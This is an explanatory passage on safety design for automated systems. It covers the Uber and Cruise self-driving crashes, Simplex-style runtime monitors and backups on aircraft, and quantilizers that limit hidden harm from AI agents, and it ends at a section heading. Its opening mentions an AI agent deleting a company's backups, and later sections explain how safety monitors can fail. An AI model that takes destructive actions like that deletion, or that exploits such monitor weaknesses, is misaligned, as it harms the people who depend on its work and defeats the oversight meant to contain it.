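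Any plan to undo an action also needs a saved copy that the action can't reach. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume that the agent deleted. An aircraft in flight can't be restored from a saved copy, so its designers need a backup controller that can take over before a bad action does damage.

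## Two self-driving car crashes: one delayed braking to check, one moved on a wrong reading

A car in traffic can't return to a saved state either, and it keeps moving while its software decides what to do. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car delayed emergency braking for a second to check whether the emergency was real, and killed a woman crossing the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, misread the collision and drove on with her underneath.

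### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents but doesn't assign legal blame, gives its main account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Just before ten at night, the car was approaching a 49-year-old woman at about 44 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk.

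To avoid her, the software had to predict where she was going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software based its predictions on an object's classification and its tracking history. The classification suggested a goal. A vehicle, for example, would normally stay in its lane. The tracking history was the series of earlier positions that showed the object's speed and direction. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as new. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were.

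| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
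| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. A few of her positions in a row would have shown that she was walking across the road, but the software discarded the earlier ones each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. She kept walking, and the software treated the situation as an emergency only 0.3 seconds later, when there was no longer room to pass her.

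### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or about 0.71 g, or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. Within these limits, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking.

When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, it withheld braking while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. The operator got no alert that this second had begun. If the danger remained afterwards, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked; if not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

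In Tempe, the car delayed braking for one second, from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried about false alarms, in which the software would brake hard for a hazard that wasn't there. The worry was reasonable because the driver behind may not stop in time. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those 25 followed hard braking.

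Cruise later had the same problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 cars that might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast behind them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation after three rear-end collisions. The causes included wrong predictions about the road user behind and wrongly perceived risks ahead. Cruise argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but it filed the recall at NHTSA's request.

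Whether a car should risk braking for a false alarm depends on how often its alarms are real. Suppose needless hard braking does one unit of harm on average, counting the occasional rear-end collision, and prompt braking for a real pedestrian prevents 1,000 units. Braking at once is the better policy if more than about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The threshold is lower when nobody is close behind, because needless braking then does little more than jolt the people in the car. Uber's car had rear-facing sensors, but in the NTSB's account, its rule for suppressing braking did not depend on whether the road behind was empty.

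The delay also applied only when the car needed to brake hard, which is usually when there is least time to spare. At 43 mph a car covers 63 feet in a second, and this one had only about 73 feet left. Braking at the full 7 m/s² after that second would have lowered the impact speed only to about 37 mph. The check finished too late for its result to make much difference, so by Howard's principle it had almost no value.

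The software could have started braking while it checked, much as an agent can start work on a guess. If it had increased braking at the permitted rate for one second, then released the brakes when it found a false alarm, the car would have lost less than 6 mph. The car could soon have regained that speed, and most drivers behind could have coped with the slowdown.

### How much the delay contributed

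The NTSB recorded the car's speed as 43.2 mph when the emergency began, 40.5 mph when the delay ended and 39 mph at impact. The estimates below are calculated from these speeds and are not NTSB findings.

Averaging the speeds over each interval gives a distance of about 22.3 metres between the start of the emergency and the impact. If a car starts at speed v₀ and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed is

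v = √(v₀² − 2ad).

If the car had braked from 19.3 metres per second at 7 metres per second squared over 22.3 metres, it would have hit her at just under 8 metres per second, or roughly 18 mph.

But Uber's second limit kept the car from braking fully at once. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s² per second, the speed after t seconds is v₀ − 2.5t², and the distance covered is v₀t − 5t³/6. The car would have covered the 22.3 metres in about 1.23 seconds and hit her at about 35 mph. The table adds other assumptions.

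| Braking from the start of the emergency | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| Actual crash | 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits, starting from no braking | 35 mph |
| Within both limits, starting from the car's existing slowdown | 30 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up four times as fast | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |
| 0.92 g immediately | Stops about 5 feet short |

The third row accounts for the car already slowing gently for a planned right turn. The last row uses the average braking that the Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road. Its result is too optimistic because brakes take time to respond. A lag of just 0.2 seconds would have meant an impact at about 14 mph.

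So the delay mattered, but the limit on how fast braking could build up may have mattered more. Removing the delay alone would have achieved even less than the second row suggests. At 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its two limits, so the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The car would have hit her at 35 mph instead of 39 only if the software had also been allowed to brake for a collision it couldn't prevent. Uber's rule depended only on whether the car could avoid a collision, although an impact at 18 mph is far less likely to kill than one at 39.

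The failure to predict her path came earlier and had a larger effect. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within both limits. If the software had kept her earlier positions and recognised that she was crossing, the car could have stopped in time and the suppression rule would not have applied.

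### What the NTSB blamed and what Uber changed

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. She was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

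It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Two other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB was fairly mild about action suppression, writing that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where false alarms are likely. It objected more to the lack of other protection. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could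 not prioritise conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track, where an unmodified Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

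The one-second delay relied on the operator to check the software. The NTSB noted that people monitor automation very poorly, especially when it rarely fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. An attentive operator could have acted well before the delay began, but one who was looking away had little chance of understanding the danger and braking within a second, especially without a warning.

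Uber changed several parts of the design before it returned to public roads in December 2018:

- The software no longer withheld braking in an emergency, and it braked even if it could only reduce the force of a collision.
- Braking could build up four times as fast as before.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
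- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.
- Each car carried two people, and a camera checked that the one in the driver's seat was watching the road.

Uber ran the crash data through its revised software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. It also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. This suggests the delay may have been unnecessary, but the evidence is limited because the figures came from Uber, the cars were driving on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and Uber had improved other parts of the software at the same time. The result might not hold at 45 mph, where a false alarm is also more dangerous.

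### The Cruise taxi that stopped and then moved

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody inside. The Cruise car began braking at 19.1 mph and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her.

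Cruise described this first impact as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent the braking command about half a second after she entered. Few human drivers could have reacted in time, but fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of automated cars.

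About a twentieth of a second after it stopped, the car set off again. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after many others, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). The software chose between the two using features such as the point of impact, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over.

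Exponent identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position. The last error came from the map. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had little reason to pull over.

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one of its wheels slipped against her legs, and the software detected that the car wasn't moving as it should. Otherwise it might have continued for as much as 100 feet. The wheel sensors gave a check independent of the mistaken classification, but only after the car had started moving. The software never recognised that somebody was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

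Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona could have recognised what had happened. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and saw and heard the events, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have blocked a lane for a few more seconds. Cruise had been criticised because its stranded cars repeatedly held up traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects this influenced the company to design its cars to clear the road quickly after a collision.

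The woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said the car would have stayed still with the update. The investigations Cruise commissioned leave some questions open. In the report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, Quinn Emanuel left the question of the cars' safety to engineering experts. Koopman notes that the public version of Exponent's study has many redactions, and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

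### Choosing what to do while checking

Uber's car in Tempe should have braked before it finished checking. While it checked, it kept going towards a person at more than 40 mph, so every moment of delay made the outcome worse. Cruise's car in San Francisco had already stopped, and waiting a few more seconds would have done almost no harm, so it should have checked before moving again.

A designer can't solve this by labelling one action safe. Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in a busy lane may cause another. Here it was dangerous because the software assumed, without a separate check, that nobody was under the car. The same poor information that led to the wrong classification also kept the software from detecting the woman. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it is clear where every pedestrian and cyclist is,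 including anyone who might be underneath.

It helps to choose what the car does during a check separately from what it does afterwards. If there may be a person ahead, the car can slow down while its software identifies the object. If it has already stopped after a collision, it can stay put while a remote assistant looks at the camera feeds. Both choices limit the harm if the software is wrong and leave other options open.

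Standing still can also be dangerous. Simulated pedestrians often walked into Iqbal's stopped robot, and a car that stops on a railway crossing needs to leave quickly. A designer can allow for such cases, but the car should need good evidence that it is in one. The San Francisco car relied on a wrong estimate of the point of impact and a faulty map. Staying still would have done so little harm that even a small chance of a trapped pedestrian should have been enough to keep the car from moving.

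### What rules and standards require

Cruise's car pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, a set of definitions for automated driving published by the engineering body SAE International. Koopman explains that the 2021 edition uses the term for a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible, and SAE does not present J3016 as a safety standard. A car can therefore meet the definition even if it stops in a bad place or makes a dangerous manoeuvre on the way to a stop.

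Arizona put the same idea in an executive order less than three weeks before the Tempe crash. Companies testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the cars could reach a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, if the automated system failed. The NTSB found that Arizona had no process for verifying these statements. The requirement did not apply to Uber's car, which had an operator.

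A fallback that starts only after a detected fault might not have helped in either crash. Uber's software reported no faults during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. Both systems worked as designed but still misinterpreted what was happening, and such a fallback does not protect against that kind of error.

Federal guidance from 2017 listed fallback behaviour and behaviour after a crash among 12 safety topics for developers to consider, but it was voluntary and gave few details. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, NHTSA had set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving or automatic emergency braking. The NTSB recommended that developers be required to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate them.

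California's ordinary traffic law deals more directly with uncertainty. A driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep that person safe. Koopman argues that the Cruise car may have broken this rule before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was walking through the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she ended up back in its lane. NHTSA also investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

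## Aircraft that fly an unproven controller with a proven backup

Uber's car in Tempe had no working automatic backup because Volvo's emergency braking was switched off. Aircraft engineers have a design that always keeps a backup. An unproven controller flies the aircraft, a monitor checks its commands, and a simple, proven controller takes over while it can still save the aircraft. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers now call this family of designs runtime assurance.

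The main advantage of this design is that engineers don't have to prove the main controller safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if its odds are about one in a billion. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need more than a century to log a billion hours, so flight tests can't show that a neural network meets this standard. With runtime assurance, engineers verify the monitor and the backup instead, and they don't have to repeat that work each time the main controller changes.

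### Testing where a command leads

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. A programmer has proved that a slow sorting program works but can't prove the same for a faster one. The system runs the fast program first, with a timer set to its promised running time. A proven component prevents the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items, then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. With a one-second timer and a slow program that needs ten seconds, the answer is always right and takes little more than 11 seconds at worst.

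Commands to an aircraft are harder to check because there may be no way to tell in time whether one is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command, whether or not the command is correct.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses simpler control laws that were developed for the 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

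### How close to a wall a vehicle may accelerate

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it meets every safety limit. An admissible state is recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A car heading for a wall at 100 mph from two feet away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one. The switching rule allows the main controller's action only if the next state will be recoverable, and otherwise uses the backup.

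Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at 10 m/s. It can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and its computer makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The backup brakes, and needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from speed v. The monitor adds the distance the vehicle would cover in the next interval to the distance it would then need to stop.

| Action for the next 0.1 seconds | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Total needed |
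|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.975 m | 9.5 m/s | 9.025 m | 10.00 m |
| Keep the same speed | 1.000 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.000 m | 11.00 m |
| Accelerate | 1.025 m | 10.5 m/s | 11.025 m | 12.05 m |

If the main controller commands acceleration, the monitor allows it only if the wall is at least 12.05 metres away. At 12.2 metres, the vehicle accelerates, which leaves it 11.175 metres from the wall and needing 11.025 metres to stop. Accelerating again would require 13.175 metres, so the backup brakes and the vehicle stops 15 centimetres short. The monitor doesn't assess whether accelerating towards the wall is useful.

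The vehicle would need 21.25 metres before it could accelerate if decisions came every half second, and 35 metres if they came every second. A slow check therefore forces the backup to take over earlier, even if the check is always right.

Designers often avoid simulating each action by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin, which is the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the length of one interval. The vehicle's spare distance, meaning the distance left minus the distance needed to stop, can shrink at up to twice the vehicle's speed. At 10.5 m/s, that is 2.1 metres per interval, so the monitor would take over below 12.1 metres, almost the same as under the exact rule. But a single margin based on a top speed of 30 m/s would make the monitor take over below 16 metres at 10.5 m/s.

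The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as its next action would be allowed, the system may switch rapidly back and forth, which can wear out parts and jolt passengers. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems that avoid this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met.

### The F-16 system that pulls up by itself

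Since autumn 2014, F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a backup meant to keep them from flying into the ground. In this case, the pilot is the unproven controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin. It uses GPS and a stored terrain map, and it predicts the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path, with a safety buffer, would hit the ground, Auto GCAS flies the manoeuvre and stops as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. A pilot can dive straight at a mountain without triggering it, as long as there is still room to pull up.

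In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers made the system wait, although an earlier rescue would leave more room for error. They required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, it doesn't start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a system it relies on has failed. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

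The collision-avoidance system puts preventing collisions last among its priorities because pilots could turn it off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably do so after a single false alarm in which the aircraft pulled up for no reason. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but 30% of pilots turn it off because of false alarms. It would prevent about 69% of crashes overall. A version that stays on in every aircraft and prevents 90% would be much more effective.

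To decide how late an automatic recovery should start, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up would just scrape the ground. They counted any earlier automatic recovery as a nuisance, because an alert pilot might still have been about to act. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 1,000 feet in 1.5 seconds.

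Auto GCAS waits only while it can still complete the recovery. Uber's car also waited, but its one-second delay began when it had almost no time left to stop.

### Pilots saved and protection lost

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. This is strong evidence of reliability, but it doesn't prove that failures are extremely rare. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 recoveries would have about a one in five chance of completing 1,670 without a failure.

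*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that Auto GCAS had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019, and cites a forecast that it would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* now credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also states that flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. That would prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths, but the estimate comes from the system's developer and applies only when the system is on and working.

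Auto GCAS can fail along with the rest of the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on an F-16 that had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. In less than 30 seconds, it began to lose essential systems, including its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS. The pilot lost Auto GCAS's protection just when instruments that show where the horizon is had also failed, though its loss didn't cause the emergency.

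In December 2023, another F-16 crashed off South Korea after its navigation system and the backup failed in bad weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). The pilot ejected safely. Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position and orientation to predict a recovery path. Its designers required it to stay inactive after such a failure, because a recovery based on false readings could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

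### Keeping the last plan that passed

Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance. In a crowded or changing place, no single manoeuvre may always work, and a program that plans a new one each time may be too complex to prove correct. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that the backup needs no such proof if the system checks each plan before relying on it:

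1. The system starts with a stored plan that has passed the check, such as braking to a stop.
2. The main controller proposes an action for the next interval, and the backup proposes a plan to follow it.
3. The monitor simulates the action and then the plan. Every state along the way must be admissible, and the plan must end somewhere the system can stay safe indefinitely.
4. If the check succeeds in time, the system takes the action and stores the new plan. Otherwise, it carries out the next step of the old plan.

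The system always has a plan that has passed the check. If the check on a new plan runs out of time, the vehicle near the wall follows the earlier plan and brakes. It may brake unnecessarily, but a late answer can't make it hit the wall. As long as the earlier plan is still valid, a time limit on checking makes the system more cautious without making it less safe.

The plan's final state depends on the machine. A car's plan can end with the car stopped. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its plan may end with it circling in clear air, and a spacecraft's may end in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become less accurate as plans get longer. A plan can also become unsafe if something unexpected moves into its path, so the check has to allow for what other vehicles and people might do.

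Mehmood and colleagues tested the design with neural networks controlling groups of F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the researchers proved that the aircraft, as modelled, would not collide.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

A more recent test used a real aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that they installed on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI program can also fly. Instead of switching abruptly to the backup, Guardrails mixes its commands with the pilot's:

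command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, if it began the turn immediately. The constant β determines how close to the limit the aircraft gets before the backup has a noticeable share of the control. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have 5% of the control at a margin of 300 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

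A gradual system can permit more than a switch does. If the vehicle is 11.5 metres from the wall and its main controller commands full acceleration, a switch would brake hard. But the vehicle could accelerate at 2.4 m/s² for one interval and still stop before reaching the wall.

The VISTA completed all 14 tests in five flights in September 2024. The tests limited altitude, g-forces and where the aircraft could go, and in some of them the pilot deliberately tried to break several limits at once. In one test, he tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft between those altitudes and always left him partial control.

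The g-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a g. The researchers had limited only the commands, because in their simplified model the aircraft never overshoots a command, but the real aircraft did. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing but take more control from the pilot.

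Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a way to supervise AI controllers too, but a human flew every test. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on who gives the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits tests the system hard. Still, one pilot can try only a few kinds of bad command in five flights, and a neural network might produce others.

A language model helped guide Iqbal's simulated robot, and the robot's rule of braking at the last safe moment resembles the rule in Auto GCAS.

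### Where the guarantee can fail

The monitor's calculation depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. Suppose the road to the wall is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², but the model still uses 5. The monitor would allow the vehicle to accelerate with 12.05 metres left, and the vehicle would hit the wall at 4.7 m/s. A designer who is unsure of the brakes can use the lower figure, but the monitor would then forbid accelerating with less than 14.8 metres left, even on a dry road.

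Bad measurements have the same effect. If the sensor overstates the distance by half a metre, the vehicle could hit the wall at about 2.2 m/s. Missing the wall altogether is much worse, because the monitor will then approve everything. A monitor that relies on the same neural network as the main controller to detect obstacles will miss whatever that network misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the design to perception too, pairing machine learning with a separate, verifiable safety component. Different methods or sensors are less likely to make the same mistake, though heavy fog could affect several of them at once.

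The monitor and the backup also have to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If that controller can overwrite the backup's memory or use up its computing time, a proven backup doesn't help. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that the unproven software can't corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time.

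Some situations have no good backup. Even a robot that stops may be in somebody's path. An AI office assistant can restore a file from a saved copy, but it has no sure way to recover money once a bank transfer has gone to a stranger. To follow the equivalent of the switching rule, the assistant would have to refuse any transfer that the bank couldn't cancel afterwards, which would rule out many ordinary payments.

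A monitor can also be too cautious. If it underestimates the recoverable set, it will keep interrupting sound actions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules worked out in advance need very little computing in operation but become overly cautious if the safe region they are based on is too restrictive. Another approach gives the main controller some information from the backup so that it avoids triggering a takeover. *Synergistic Simplex* credits an earlier design, Neural Simplex, with doing this in a limited way.

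Even a perfect monitor can't make a bad controller useful. If the controller keeps accelerating toward a wall, the backup will keep stopping it, and the vehicle will stay intact but never get anywhere. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise designers to have some confidence in the main controller before adding runtime assurance. The monitor also won't intervene if an aircraft flies safely to the wrong airport, because every state along the way is recoverable.

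## Quantilizers: limiting the risk of actions that cannot be checked

The monitor on an F-16 works because engineers can define in advance what counts as hitting the ground. An agent with a broad task, such as making money for a company, could do harm in ways that nobody has listed, so no monitor can test for all of them. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent for this situation called a quantilizer. It limits how much more often it takes any harmful action than people already do, without looking for hidden harm.

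MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, might crash the market in the process because its goal doesn't include avoiding crashes.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

A quantilizer makes a decision in three steps:

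1. It starts from a distribution of actions that somebody trusts to be mostly harmless. This could be what people usually do in the same situation, with common actions weighted more heavily than rare ones.
2. It ranks these actions by estimated value.
3. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping the original weights.

With q = 1, the agent imitates people. As q shrinks, it comes closer to taking the best action a person might conceivably take.

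Suppose people choose among 10,000 equally common actions, and one of them causes a disaster that the value estimate misses. In the worst case, that action ranks first, so a maximiser would always choose it. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 1,000 actions, so the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 100, and the chance rises to one in 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe.

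### Why the limit covers harms nobody thought of

Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. It gives the other actions a probability of zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. For every action, therefore,

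Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The proof assumes only that the harm h is never negative, so the limit holds even for harms the designers never considered.

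Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher estimated value. Since no action may have a probability above p(a)/q, the best an agent can do is act as a quantilizer does and give the top-ranked action its full allowance, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

A maximiser has no such limit, because it puts all its probability on one action, however rarely people take it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that a common compromise, maximising estimated value plus a bonus for acting like a person, has the same problem. The agent still chooses a single action, which could do unlimited harm.

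The right q depends on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose estimated values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average over the top fraction is 1 − q/2. If a disaster has probability p in the trusted distribution and does harm L, the worst-case net value is

1 − q/2 − pL/q,

which is highest at q = √(2pL). The table uses p = 1/10,000 and L = 200.

| q | Average estimated value | Highest chance of disaster | Worst-case net value |
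|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 100 | −1.005 |

The best result, 0.80 at q = 0.2, equals the house seller's when each offer cost him 0.02. A quantilizer can search the same way, drawing actions from the trusted distribution until one reaches the threshold for the top fifth. That takes five draws on average, and each draw adds at most pL = 0.02 of expected harm. If pL is above 0.5, even imitation has a negative net value, and the agent should decline.

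### More search brings more risk

Many programs use a simpler method, best-of-n selection, in which they generate n candidates and take the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probability of each outcome. If F is the chance that a single candidate scores no higher than a, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-n selects a with probability

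Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

Because F and F⁻ are at most 1, this is never more than n(F − F⁻), which is n times the chance of getting a in one draw. Best-of-n therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A program using best-of-n can pick a disastrous action only if that action is among the n candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 is disastrous and always scores highest, the chance of disaster is about one in 1,000 with ten candidates, one in 100 with 100 candidates, and 63% with 10,000.

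The benefit of considering more candidates grows much more slowly than the possible risk. Beirami and colleagues proved that the best of n candidates outscores a single new one at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from ten candidates to 100 raises this limit from 91% to 99%, but makes the possible risk ten times as great.

An agent's limited computing power can therefore protect people by accident. If a firm moves its assistant to a computer ten times as fast and the assistant examines ten times as many candidates, the chance of disaster could rise almost tenfold. With the numbers in the table, a best-of-n agent should stop at six candidates even if examining more would take no time or computation. Calculating the value of computation wouldn't lead it to stop there, because its estimates leave out the hidden harm.

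### What happens when the score is imperfect

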